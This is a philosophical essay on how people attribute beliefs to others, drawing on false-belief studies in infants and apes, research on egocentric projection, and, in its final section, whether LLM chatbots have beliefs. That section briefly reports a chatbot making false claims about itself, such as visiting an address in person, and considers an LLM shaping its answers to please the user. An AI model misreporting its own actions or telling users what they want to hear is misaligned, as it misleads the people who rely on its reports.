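Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman pointed out that, even if the infant results were solid, the infants might be using a rule about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Someone could learn this rule by watching people, without any idea that people have beliefs. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants’ to children's appreciation of belief*, similarly argue that infants have unconscious knowledge of regularities in what people do, while the standard test requires a child to consider an agent's perspective on his own reasons for acting.

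Ravi might use a rule like this. If he has noticed that engineers who recommend a lower weight limit usually vote to close the bridge at the next meeting, he can predict Lena's vote without having a view about what she believes.

Researchers needed a test in which such rules would not help. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed one that uses goggles. Subjects first try on a pair that they either can or cannot see through, then watch someone else wearing the same kind. Because the two kinds look identical from the outside and the other person behaves the same way in both, subjects must use their own experience with the goggles to tell whether that person can see.

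In 2011, Senju and colleagues combined this idea with a false-belief test. Their experiment was the model for the one that Kano, Krupenye and colleagues report in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Of 36 infants about 18 months old, half wore an opaque blindfold and half wore a trick blindfold that looked the same but that they could see through. They then watched a video in which an actor sees a puppet put a toy in one of two boxes and then puts on a blindfold like theirs. While she is wearing it, the puppet takes the toy away. She then removes the blindfold and is about to reach through one of two windows. Of the 18 infants who had worn the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first at the window near the box that had held the toy, compared with 6 of the 18 who had worn the trick one. The infants who had worn the trick blindfold had reason to think she had seen the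 puppet take the toy, so they had no reason to expect her to reach for either box.

Kano and colleagues adapted the test for 47 great apes, mostly chimpanzees and bonobos. The apes first saw objects either disappear behind an opaque white cloth barrier or remain visible behind one that looked the same from a distance but was translucent from close up. They then watched a video in which Kong, a person in an ape costume, hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. The man hurries behind the barrier. Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches towards a point between the boxes for six seconds.

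Kano and colleagues timed how long each ape looked at the box where the man had last seen the object and how long it looked at the other box. They divided the difference by the total, so an ape that looked at that box for three seconds and the other for one would score 0.5. Apes that knew the barrier to be opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, while those that knew it to be translucent showed no preference. The evidence is modest because 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first.

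Critics also revised the behavioural rule. An ape may learn from its own experience only that the barrier blocks a line of sight, and then apply a rule that people search where they last had a clear line of sight to the object. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment does not exclude this, but they think it excludes the original rule because the apes reacted differently to the same actions.

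Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggested that infants and apes may keep track of where someone last encountered an object without representing a belief about it. This would let them predict where the person will search, but not understand mistakes about identity. Suppose Lena knows that bearing 4 has corroded, but does not realise that it is the one everybody calls the east bearing. She believes that bearing 4 needs replacing and that the east bearing is fine. An observer who tracked only which objects she had encountered could not describe her mistake, because both beliefs are about the same object.

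These tests make inference from one's own case the sign of understanding another mind. For Mill, one's own case was evidence that other minds exist. Here it distinguishes subjects who consider what someone else can see from subjects who rely only on what people do. The infants know that the toy has gone, but those who had worn the opaque blindfold still expect the actor to look for it. They use their own case to work out what she could see, and they must do so without attributing to her their own belief about where the toy is.

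Ravi could use his own case in the same way. Suppose he knows from experience that he can't make out fine cracks in the scanned drawings the firm circulates, and Lena had only the scans. He can infer that she has not seen the cracks he found in the originals. This inference relies on a fact about his own eyesight, not his opinion of the bridge, and it is a good one if her eyesight is no better than his and she had no other source.

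A person can also legitimately learn such things without first-hand experience. The firm's archivist could have told Ravi about the scans, and a person blind from birth can know that other people cannot see through a brick wall. The experimenters rely on the infants' and apes' own experience because it rules out other explanations of their behavior.

### Knowledge before belief

Jennifer Nagel, and later Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, have argued that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. If this is right, psychologists who treat the false-belief test as the test of a theory of mind have concentrated on the less basic ability. People often need to know only who knows what. O'Neill's two-year-olds gave more help to parents who had missed something, and they could have done so by treating the parents as ignorant, without attributing a false belief to them. Josep Call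 and Michael Tomasello concluded in 2008 that chimpanzees understand some mental states but probably not false beliefs. The two rules that Hedger and Fabricius describe also give children a way to reason about knowledge before they can reason about belief.

Attributing knowledge also involves more than reporting one's own beliefs. Ravi can think that Lena does not know something he knows, such as what the photographs show, or that she knows a load test result he has not seen. In both cases he represents a difference between her mind and his without attributing a false belief to her.

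A defender of belief can question whether children understand knowledge much earlier than belief. If 15-month-olds really expect people to act on false beliefs, then an understanding of belief does not come much later than an understanding of knowledge, and older children fail the standard test because of the demands it places on them. This reply depends on how strong the infant results are. But ManyBabies 2 provides little support for the knowledge-first view either, because the toddlers did not reliably distinguish knowledge from ignorance, so the evidence from that method cannot settle the question for either side.

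Whichever comes first, Ravi has to state his claim about Lena in terms of belief, not knowledge, to find out whether it depends on his own opinion of the bridge. If he thought the bridge was sound, he could say that she believes it is unsafe but not that she knows it is, since people can know only what is true.

### From a capacity to a single attribution

Ravi is an adult and would no doubt say that Sally will look in her basket, but that doesn't show he used the same ability when he read Lena's report. He can check any attribution by asking whether he would still make it if his own opinion were different. If he would still say that Lena thinks the bridge is unsafe even if he thought it was safe, with her report and everything she had seen unchanged, his claim does not depend on his own view. The theory-of-mind standard is the requirement that an attribution be based on the target's own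 information, so that it can differ from what the reader believes.

This question concerns what Ravi would say if his own opinion were different, whereas Nozick's sensitivity condition concerns what he would say if Lena's were. Someone who simply projects will fail both.

Ravi is well placed to answer this question because he thought the bridge was sound until he saw the photographs. If Lena's report had arrived the week before, he might have read it as routine caution. If he now reads the same sentences as a sign that she is worried, only his opinion has changed. His answer may be unreliable, though, because Krueger and Clement found that warning students about projection did not reduce it. He could get better evidence by showing the report to 20 colleagues, ten who think the bridge is unsafe and ten who think it is sound. If eight in the first group say Lena thinks it is unsafe, but only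 three in the second group do, the colleagues' own opinions are probably affecting how they read her report.

Researchers can easily make this comparison with a large language model, an AI system trained to predict and produce text, by asking it the same question about a true claim and a false one. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) includes tasks of this kind. In some, the model has to confirm that a user holds a belief he has just stated. In others, the believer is a third person, such as Mary or James. The correct answer doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, because a person who sincerely says he believes something false does believe it. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, who developed these tasks and published further results in 2025, found that models did markedly worse when the belief was false, especially when it was the user's own rather than a third person's. Current models are newer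 than the ones tested. The tested models may have been trying to correct the user and not have lost track of what he believed, but an answer that changes with the truth of the claim still fails the standard.

Ravi's question detects projection and incomplete quarantine, but it also flags the inference that Lena thinks the bridge is unsafe because it plainly is and she has seen the evidence. Ravi would not have drawn that inference if he had thought the bridge was safe. This standard can be too strict. Someone who sees a friend look at a red shirt in good light, and concludes that she thinks it is red, would have concluded something else if he had thought the shirt was white. His inference is still a good one, because he would hardly have thought it was white unless it was, and then she would have thought so too. So failing the test does not prove that an attribution is unjustified. It shows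 that the person making the attribution is relying on his own judgement of the facts and needs a reason to think the target would judge them the same way. Such a reason is easier to find for the colour of a shirt than for the safety of a bridge.

An engineer could pass the test without using any evidence about what Lena thinks. If he assumed that all engineers always think the worst, he would say that Lena thinks the bridge is unsafe, whatever he thought himself and whatever she had written. To rule this out, we also have to ask what he would say if her information had been different. An invented comparison of four readers shows why both questions are needed. We assume for now that Lena's calculations are a reliable guide to what she thinks. Each entry gives what that reader would say she thinks.

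| How the reader decides | He thinks it unsafe; her calculations point to unsafe | He thinks it sound; her calculations point to unsafe | He thinks it unsafe; her calculations point to sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes his own opinion | Unsafe | Sound | Unsafe |
| Assumes that engineers always think the worst | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Assumes that she must be wrong | Sound | Unsafe | Sound |
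| Follows her calculations | Unsafe | Unsafe | Sound |

In the first case, Lena and the reader agree, so only the reader who assumes that she must be wrong gives the wrong answer. Hedger and Fabricius want to give children a true-belief test as well as a false-belief test to catch this error. In the second case, the reader who attributes his own opinion to Lena gets it wrong. In the third, both he and the reader who assumes that engineers always think the worst get it wrong. Only the last reader gives the right answer every time.

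Even he may be wrong about Lena if her calculations are a poor guide to her opinion. She may have copied them from an older report, or she may distrust the method that the client made her use. Likewise, if Ravi takes every cautious report as proof that its author thinks the bridge unsafe, his own opinion of the bridge will not affect his conclusion about Lena, but he would often be wrong if many engineers write cautiously about every bridge. The standard excludes one source of error but does not show that the remaining evidence is reliable.

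Ravi can check whether his answer about Lena would change if he changed his mind about the bridge. This check can also miss other beliefs that he projects onto her. He might keep his opinion of the bridge out of his reading but assume that Lena means the same thing by "unsafe" as he does, or that she accepts the same level of risk. His answer would then stay the same, but he would still be attributing something of his own to her. He has to repeat the check for each assumption that affects the result.

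None of this depends on whether Ravi has a theory of mind. A three-year-old who says that Sally will look in the basket, when the marble has been there all along, may be right without having considered her beliefs, and an adult reading a colleague's report can do the same. Even adults who would never fail the Sally–Anne test tend to assume that other people know what they themselves know, so someone's ability to represent a belief he rejects is no evidence that he did so in a particular case. Nor is it enough that he could have given good reasons if asked. Arthur had good grounds for his belief but was unjustified because he did not use them. If Ravi would have said, before opening Lena's report, that she agreed with him, his ability to understand that people can be mistaken does not justify his claim.

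## How accurate people are when they start from their own beliefs

Ravi can understand that Lena might be mistaken and still misread her. A reliabilist would want to know how often people in his position are right. Psychologists have studied how strongly people's own views influence their judgements of what others think, and how accurate those judgements are. These are separate questions, because someone can rely less on his own view without becoming more accurate.

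### Adjusting from one's own view

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people work out another person's perspective by starting from their own and adjusting it in steps. This resembles Gordon's idea that an onlooker keeps his own beliefs and modifies them as needed, but it also predicts that someone who stops adjusting at the first answer that seems plausible will tend to stop too close to his own perspective.

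Participants took longer to say that another person would perceive something differently from them than to say that the person would perceive it the same way. This is expected if people start from their own perception and have to adjust it to reach a different answer. Their judgements were more egocentric when they had to hurry or were inclined to accept plausible answers they reached early, and less egocentric when they had an incentive to be accurate.

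Suppose Ravi is 90 per cent confident that the bridge is unsafe and is estimating how confident Lena is. He remembers that she has not seen the photographs of the bearing, and he thinks someone with her file could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent confident. He works down from his own 90 and stops at 70, the first plausible figure he reaches. A colleague who is only 10 per cent confident has the same evidence about Lena and also allows for what she has not seen. The colleague finds the same range plausible, but works up from 10 and stops at 30. If Lena is really 50 per cent confident, both estimates are wrong by 20 points, each in the direction of the estimator's own opinion.

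The effect of incentives suggests that the size of the bias depends partly on effort. But Krueger and Clement's students kept projecting too much even after a warning and feedback. People may keep adjusting when they have an incentive, but they can't learn from a warning how far to adjust. If so, Ravi's passing remarks about Lena are more likely to reflect his own opinion than remarks he knows he will have to defend.

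### Adults and the false-belief test

Adults rarely fail the Sally–Anne test, but a task that Birch and Bloom published in 2007 leaves more room for error because it asks for probabilities. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) used a modified version in four experiments with 286 people. In the story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister Denise moves it to a red container and then rearranges all four containers in the room. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each one.

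Vicki has no reason to think that the violin is in the red container. But participants who received no special instructions gave that container average probabilities of 21 to 39 per cent across four experiments. Those told to put themselves in Vicki's position and remember that she might see things differently gave it averages of 17 to 30 per cent. This small improvement was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the experiments.

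These figures probably overstate the curse of knowledge. Because Denise has rearranged the containers, participants might expect Vicki to go to the wrong one for reasons unrelated to where the violin is. To isolate the effect of knowing the violin's location, researchers would have to compare these participants with people who know that Denise moved it but not where she put it. Still, the improvement after the instruction suggests that at least part of the error was egocentric. Ravi could make the same kind of error with the photographs. He may know that Lena has not seen them and still somewhat overestimate the chance that she is worried about the bearing.

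### Measuring egocentrism and accuracy separately

In the violin task, a less egocentric answer is automatically more accurate, because Vicki's belief is false in the story. Eyal and colleagues point out that many studies of perspective taking share this feature. Researchers choose pairs such as buyers and sellers, or Republicans and Democrats, because they already know that the two sides see things differently. Participants who project their own views less will then be more accurate, even if they have learned nothing about the other side.

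To measure egocentrism separately from accuracy, researchers need three answers to each question: the predictor's own, the predictor's guess at the target's answer, and the target's actual answer. A guess is more egocentric the closer it is to the predictor's own answer, and more accurate the closer it is to the target's actual answer.

Ravi and Lena might each rate the statement "this bridge is unsafe" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ravi answers 6. If he predicts that Lena will also answer 6, his prediction is as egocentric as possible. A prediction of 3 is much less egocentric, but it is more accurate only if she answers 4 or lower. If she answers 5, it misses by two points, while the egocentric prediction misses by one. Ravi may do better to predict his own answer if he doesn't know which way Lena differs from him or overestimates how much she does.

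### Trying harder to take the other person's perspective

Eyal and colleagues described their planned comparisons to 336 people. About 68 per cent predicted that participants told to take the other person's perspective would be more accurate, and 16 per cent predicted that they would be less accurate.

The experiments covered many kinds of judgement. In one task, participants looked at 24 photographs of faces and said whether each person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. In another, 81 people watched ten videos of strangers answering personal questions, half of them untruthfully, and tried to tell which answers were true. Ravi made a similar judgement when he decided that the contractor was insincere. Guessing would give an average of five correct answers out of ten. Participants without instructions averaged 4.9, and those who tried to adopt the speaker's perspective averaged 4.8.

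In a role-play with business students, one student played a manager who was sure he deserved promotion, and the other played a partner in the firm who privately gave him a 10 per cent chance. After talking for 20 minutes, each estimated how likely the other thought the promotion was. The average errors for the two roles were 21 and 22 percentage points among students given no instructions about perspective, and 28 and 25 points among those told to see the conversation through the other's eyes. Neither increase was statistically significant.

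Across all 25 experiments, the instruction made people slightly less accurate, by about 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). The effect was not reliable in individual experiments, and it was reversed in one test of whether smiles were genuine. Eyal and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no sign of a systematic benefit, despite looking for one in many tasks. They could not explain why accuracy fell. Thinking harder did not seem to be the reason, because participants told to think especially hard did about as well as those given no instructions.

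In an experiment with romantic partners, imagining being their partner made people less egocentric but little more accurate. Participants predicted how far their partner would agree with 21 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". The predictions of those who imagined being their partner differed from their own opinions by an average of 1.55 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.21 for those given no instructions. But their predictions were hardly any closer to their partner's answers, missing by 1.52 points compared with 1.56. They got slightly more answers exactly right, but that gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. In several experiments, researchers told other participants to assume that the other person saw everything exactly as they themselves did. These participants projected their own views far more than people given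 no instructions, but were not significantly less accurate.

Considering another person's perspective may still be useful despite these results. The experiments tested only whether extra effort helped, because participants without special instructions were already trying to work out what someone else thought. Eyal and colleagues also accept that perspective taking may remind people of something they know about the target and would otherwise overlook. Ravi, for example, might remember that nobody sent Lena the photographs. But once he has taken that into account, more imagining will not tell him how she weighed the load figures.

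### Asking instead

In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted the other's answers to 20 statements of the same kind. Some predictors received no special instructions, and some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements, some about all of them and some about only half. Their partners answered in ordinary words, which the predictors later had to convert into numbers.

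| What the predictor did | Average error (points) | Exactly right, of 20 | Thought they had right, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

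Asking the partner questions clearly improved accuracy, but imagining the partner's day increased the average error. People who asked about half the statements became more accurate only on that half. The statements were designed to be unrelated, so one answer revealed little about the others. Ravi might learn more by asking Lena about a similar bridge, but only if her opinions about the two bridges are connected.

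The predictors had little idea how well they were doing. Those who asked about everything thought they had about two more answers right than those without instructions, and the two groups rated their overall confidence about the same. So even if Ravi feels sure that he knows Lena's mind, he can't conclude from this that he has used a good method.

The uninstructed couples did better than they would have by projecting. Their predictions missed by 1.46 points on average. If they had always given their own answer, they would have missed by 1.77 points, the average difference between the partners' own answers. By contrast, Eyal and colleagues say that the married couples Hoch studied would have been more accurate if they had projected completely. Whether people do better by relying on what they think they know about each other than by assuming agreement evidently depends on the couple and the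 questions.

Asking for someone's opinion may also change it, as it might if Ravi mentioned the photographs to Lena. Partners who discussed every statement ended up with somewhat more similar views than couples who were given no instructions.

### Whether misreading is common

These experiments show that people often make mistakes and that trying harder may not help, but they don't measure how often people misread one another in ordinary life. Spaulding argues in *Mind Misreading* that this happens regularly and that philosophers have neglected it by concentrating on how mindreading succeeds.

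She distinguishes quick judgements from careful ones. When little depends on the answer, people save effort by projecting their own beliefs onto anyone they perceive as similar and applying stereotypes to anyone they perceive as different. Projection works if the similarity is real and people are right about their own minds. If they notice only that someone shares their profession, for example, they may overlook a difference in background or information that matters more. A man who wrongly thinks he is free of racial prejudice may assume the same of a friend who shares his prejudices, and so be wrong about both of them.

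Careful judgements can go wrong too. People may be too tired or distracted to look beyond the obvious signs, or may compare the situation with one that is not really like it, a mistake they are especially likely to miss when the situation seems familiar. Self-interest can also distort their judgement. One example is what psychologists call naive realism, in which people think that they see things as they are and that those who disagree are biased. Ravi may be doing this when he dismisses the contractor.

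Spaulding applies the same point to disagreements between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Because people tend to overrate their own competence, she thinks someone who disagrees with an apparent peer should become less confident in his view. This does not yet apply to Ravi and Lena, since he has seen photographs that she has not. If she saw them and still thought the bridge was sound, he would have a reason to doubt his opinion.

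Spaulding later developed her case in a book, and Westra replied to it in *When is mindreading accurate?* He compares a list of biases to a list of optical illusions. Nobody concludes from the dozens of illusions that human vision is unreliable, because people seldom encounter them. Similarly, a list of the ways people misread one another doesn't show how often they do so.

Westra also thinks that the quick methods may work well. Someone who assumes that the people around him know that today is Tuesday, or that dark clouds mean rain, will almost never be wrong. People also spend much of their time with others who think as they do, which makes projection more reliable. Stereotypes can be accurate too, and someone who guesses that an American academic is politically liberal will usually be right. Westra adds that relying on a true stereotype can still be morally objectionable.

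According to Westra, careful thought may make people's attributions more precise without making them more accurate. If it rains on the morning of 3 July, a forecast of rain that morning and a forecast of rain in July are both correct. The first is more useful to someone planning a wedding, but it was also more likely to be wrong. Similarly, Ravi will probably be right if he says only that Lena has some concern about the bridge, but he takes a greater risk if he says that she thinks it is unsafe.

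Westra is right that Spaulding's list of biases doesn't show how often people err. But Westra's everyday examples don't show how often people err about disputed judgements, just as Ravi's general agreement with Lena didn't show that they agreed about the bridge.

### What the tests can measure

Westra also argues that no existing test can show how accurate people are overall. Researchers deliberately kept the stories in the false-belief test much simpler than real life. In a popular test for adults, which Eyal and colleagues also used, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. Someone may correctly recognise that a person looks pensive without knowing what she is thinking about.

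Studies of "empathic accuracy" come closer to measuring accuracy. Researchers film someone in conversation, show her the film and ask what she was thinking at various points. Other people watch the film and guess her thoughts, and judges rate how similar the guesses are to her reports. Westra objects that her reports may be wrong, because people can misjudge their own minds and sometimes invent plausible explanations of their behaviour without realising it. He concludes that nobody is yet justified in calling mindreading accurate or inaccurate.

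This may be too sweeping, since people are probably better at reporting their current opinion of a bridge than at reconstructing what they thought during a conversation. Eyal and colleagues also defend self-reports of conscious attitudes as the best available predictors of behaviour. But a test based on self-reports measures only how well Ravi predicts what Lena would say she thinks, which may not be what she believes.

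In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) think that existing tests also fail to answer the more basic question of how people arrive at one particular belief out of the many that would fit, because the tests narrow down the options. For example, children hear that Maxi left his chocolate in the blue cupboard and that his mother moved it to the green one while he was out. Nearly everyone over five agrees that he will look in the blue cupboard. But Maxi might know that his mother always puts food in the green cupboard, or have agreed with her that she would move it. People ignore these possibilities because they know how such stories work, whereas in ordinary life nobody has narrowed down the options for them.

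The usual theories also don't explain why some people are better than others at judging what someone else believes. Nearly all adults understand what a false belief is, so that understanding cannot account for the difference. Apperly and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies that followed children over time, in which children who did well early on tended to do well later (a correlation of 0.40). Differences in language and self-control do not fully explain this. The measures used for adults are also doubtful. Another review covered 273 studies that used 75 different measures, and scores on one measure often did not correlate with scores on another.

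They propose that a reader first thinks of a few plausible interpretations and then selects the most appropriate one, and that past dealings with other people shape both steps. They say that a good reader arrives at the interpretation that a group of people, including the target, would agree on given time to discuss it. They choose this standard because a reader's evidence always fits many sets of beliefs, and because people are not rational enough for logic to decide between those sets.

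The proposal may explain why people find the same interpretations natural, but it explains their accuracy less convincingly. If everyone in Ravi's office has seen the photographs, they may all make the same mistake and agree that Lena must be worried. Lena can correct them if she joins the discussion, but then they learn what she thinks largely by asking her.

### Likeness between reader and target

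Apperly and colleagues also describe a test by Lee and colleagues (2025) based on stories that young adults from varied backgrounds helped to write about social situations that mattered to them. Each author decided the correct interpretation of their own story, so the researchers did not have to decide what was going on in someone else's mind. The researchers gave nine test items to 2,612 adolescents and adults, who did better on a story when they were more like its author in demographic characteristics and in traits linked to conditions such as autism.

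Researchers have debated whether likeness also explains some of the difficulties autistic people have in understanding others. According to the "double empathy" account, defended by Damian Milton, autistic people may seem to have a deficit because the non-autistic majority judges their social understanding by its own standards. They might show no deficit if other autistic people judged them. The finding by Lee and colleagues fits this account, because their measure included likeness in autistic traits. But they did not test whether autistic people understand one another as well as non-autistic people do. Apperly and colleagues say a much stronger test would use stories and questions that autistic people helped write.

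A critic could add that the double empathy account does not obviously explain the older Sally–Anne result. The autistic children who failed the test pointed to where the marble actually was, and it is hard to see why they would have answered differently if Sally had been more like them. The account may still be right about everyday misunderstandings, in which people have to interpret tone, manners and unstated expectations. It is also a useful reminder that when two people misread each other, the fault need not lie with the one in the minority.

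In the study by Lee and colleagues, the people who read others most accurately were also the least affected by how similar the other person was to them, so similarity does not fully explain accuracy. They seem to have been able to adapt their interpretations to people unlike themselves. Someone who is accurate only about people like himself may just be assuming, correctly, that they think as he does.

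### What a reliabilist can conclude

The evidence suggests when starting from one's own beliefs is likely to be reliable, though it gives a reliabilist no single figure for accuracy. People are likely to do better if they have time and a reason to be accurate, can adapt to people unlike themselves, and know little that the other person does not. It also helps if the other person resembles them in ways that affect the belief in question and has seen much the same evidence. Projection is safer for commonplace beliefs than for matters of judgement, and safer when the belief attributed is vague rather than precise.

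People's accuracy depends heavily on how precise their claims are. Even the partners who asked about every statement gave the exact answer only 43 per cent of the time, which is too low for most reliabilists to count their beliefs as justified. Yet it would be strange to conclude that asking people what they think cannot justify beliefs about what they think. These partners missed by less than one point on average, so they would have been right much more often if they had claimed to know only roughly where the other person stood. Ravi could likewise make his claim more reliable by making it less specific, for example by claiming only that Lena thinks the bridge needs attention.

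Ravi's method can be reliable even if no psychologist can measure how reliable it is. For a reliabilist, then, Westra's doubts about measurement affect only our ability to tell whether Ravi's attributions are justified. The doubts are more serious for an internalist, because the couples' misplaced confidence suggests that Ravi's own sense of being right is not a good reason to trust his method.

Ravi and Lena share an employer and a profession, which makes his own opinion a better guide to hers. But he has seen evidence she hasn't, and he is making a fairly precise claim about her judgement on a question where competent engineers disagree. Starting from his own opinion is least likely to be reliable under these conditions, and a short conversation with her would probably improve his accuracy more than any amount of further thought.

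## Whether the same inferences reach AI systems

Suppose the firm gives Lena's file to a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). The chatbot writes a report much like hers and adds, "I think this bridge may be unsafe." Ravi says the chatbot thinks so too. He could take it for granted that Lena had beliefs, but he can't assume that the chatbot does, so the thick problem of other minds returns. Philosophers disagree about whether LLMs have beliefs. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a dispute between those who credit LLMs with human-like capacities and those who attribute their success to shallow pattern matching.

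### What training does to the evidence

An LLM calculates how likely each possible next word in a text is. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain how LLMs are trained in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Developers give the model the opening of an existing passage, compare its prediction with the word that follows, and adjust its internal numbers to make that word more likely. They repeat this over vast amounts of text, most of it written by people. Then people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it again to produce highly rated answers more often. To write a report, the finished system picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

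People often write about what they think, want and feel. A system trained to continue such text will produce sentences beginning "I think" whether or not it thinks anything. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, argues that this gives us a reason to discount what chatbots say about their own minds, and that we have no such reason with people. Training already explains the statements, so supposing that they are true adds nothing to the explanation. Chatbots also say things about themselves that are plainly false. When the AI company Anthropic had a chatbot run a vending machine business, the chatbot claimed to have visited an address in person and proposed to make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie.

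Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose Ravi thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the chatbot has beliefs, and a 90 per cent chance that a chatbot with beliefs would write what it wrote about the bridge. If a system without beliefs had only a 1 per cent chance of writing the same thing, reading it should raise his confidence to 99 per cent. But a system without beliefs that was trained on engineers' reports might have an 80 per cent chance of writing it, and then his confidence should rise only to 53 per cent.

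Some of a chatbot's output is stronger evidence. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that predicting the next word involves many tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be an exercise in logic. Similarly, if Lena's file contains load figures that nobody has published, a system is unlikely to get the calculation right just by repeating other reports. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an LLM that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers left out of its training all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, but it played those games just as well as the others. It had evidently learned something more general than the games it was trained on. A correct calculation is better evidence that the chatbot keeps track of facts about the bridge than the words "I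 think" are.

### Analogy and simulation without a similar mind

Mill relied on similarities in body and behaviour. The chatbot lacks a similar body, and its training explains why its behaviour resembles a person's. Hyslop's version of the argument starts from similar brains, and Sober's argument starts from common ancestors, so neither applies to the chatbot. *Talking about Large Language Models* describes such systems as "fundamentally not like us".

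Sober also allowed for other common causes, such as a shared teacher, and in a sense engineers like Ravi taught the chatbot, so Ravi's habits are some evidence of what it will write. But the Korean in a recording also comes from a Korean speaker, and nobody infers that the recording understands Korean. To infer similar beliefs from similar words, Ravi needs a reason to think that training reproduced more than the words. He already had a reason to think that he and Lena shared more than words, because she has a human brain and learned her trade as he did. The same report is therefore better evidence about what she thinks than about what a chatbot thinks.

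Simulation has a related problem, because it depends on the target working like the person simulating it, and it is unclear how far an LLM does. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some LLMs still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. Someone who imagined reading the new version carefully would not have predicted that answer.

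But people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although it was Noah who built the Ark. A simulation that allowed for hasty reading might therefore have predicted the chatbot's mistake about the surgeon. It would have been less useful for predicting that LLMs would have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". An LLM may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. Ravi can predict this mistake if he knows how the system processes text, but he would then be applying a theory rather than simulating.

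### Explaining what a chatbot does

Pargetter explained other creatures' behaviour by their beliefs without requiring that the creatures resemble him, and Dennett applied his intentional stance to chess computers. Their arguments can therefore apply to a chatbot even if Mill's cannot.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that ordinary practice gives us a reason to attribute some mental states to LLMs, though further evidence can defeat it. They borrow an example from Stevan Harnad. If you had corresponded with a pen-pal all your life, you could infer that they had a mind without meeting them, so it would be arbitrary to withdraw that inference on learning that the pen-pal was a machine. They accept that everyone who attributes minds to LLMs may be wrong, and argue only that two common reasons for thinking so are weaker than they seem.

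One reason is that LLMs sometimes fail slightly altered versions of tasks they have passed. This can be good evidence that the system lacks an ability, much as a student's failures on other teachers' tests may suggest that he memorised the answers to his own teacher's test. But a particular failure may have another explanation, as it does when LLMs miscount the letters in "strawberry". People also reason badly in predictable ways, and we don't conclude from this that they cannot reason at all.

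The other reason for denying that LLMs have beliefs is that they are "just" multiplying matrices or predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this explanation rules out belief only if it competes with an explanation in terms of belief and is the better of the two. An account of someone's neurons does not ordinarily show that she has no beliefs, so it is unclear why an account of an LLM's matrices should show that it has none. "It predicts the next word" also does not help much in working out what a chatbot will write about a bridge, because it is true whatever the chatbot writes. They concede that the objection is stronger against claims that LLMs are conscious, because the accounts of experience in the training text may be enough to explain why an LLM produces such accounts.

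They therefore distinguish states that require little of whatever has them, which on some theories include belief, from more demanding ones such as conscious experience. On one undemanding theory, which they take from Fodor, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They claim that this theory describes a real kind of mental state, even if it isn't the whole truth about human belief, and that an LLM with such states has beliefs in that sense. This position is reasonable, but it doesn't establish everything Ravi wants it to, because ordinary practice might show that the word "belief" can apply to LLMs without showing that this one believes the bridge is unsafe.

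Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether LLMs represent the world and whether they are disposed to act on what they represent. They think the evidence for representation is strong. One objection is that the chatbot has only read about bridges and has never seen one. They reply that it is still indirectly connected to bridges, because bridges caused the texts that shaped it. Many models now also take in images. Another objection is that an LLM's internal numbers stay fixed after training, while the philosopher Grace Helton holds that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to evidence. But an LLM can still respond to new information within a conversation. Ravi could show the chatbot the photographs of the bearing and see whether its verdict changed.

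Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question about action open. Software that uses an LLM to write and test code can make a plan, follow it and revise it when something fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and goals. But its goals come from the user, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that such systems typically start each session with no memory of the last. They think the most serious difficulty may be that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change an LLM's behaviour. If the chatbot calls the bridge unsafe when Ravi asks "Is it unsafe?" and sound when he asks "Is it sound?", it is hard to say that the chatbot believes either answer.

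They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the LLM may have stable beliefs but not always express them, for example because it aims to please the user. Neither would help Ravi much. He can't learn from one conversation what the chatbot would think in another if each involves a separate agent. If the LLM does have stable beliefs, it may still just be agreeing with him, and he should at least avoid giving his own opinion before he asks.

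### Belief on the surface

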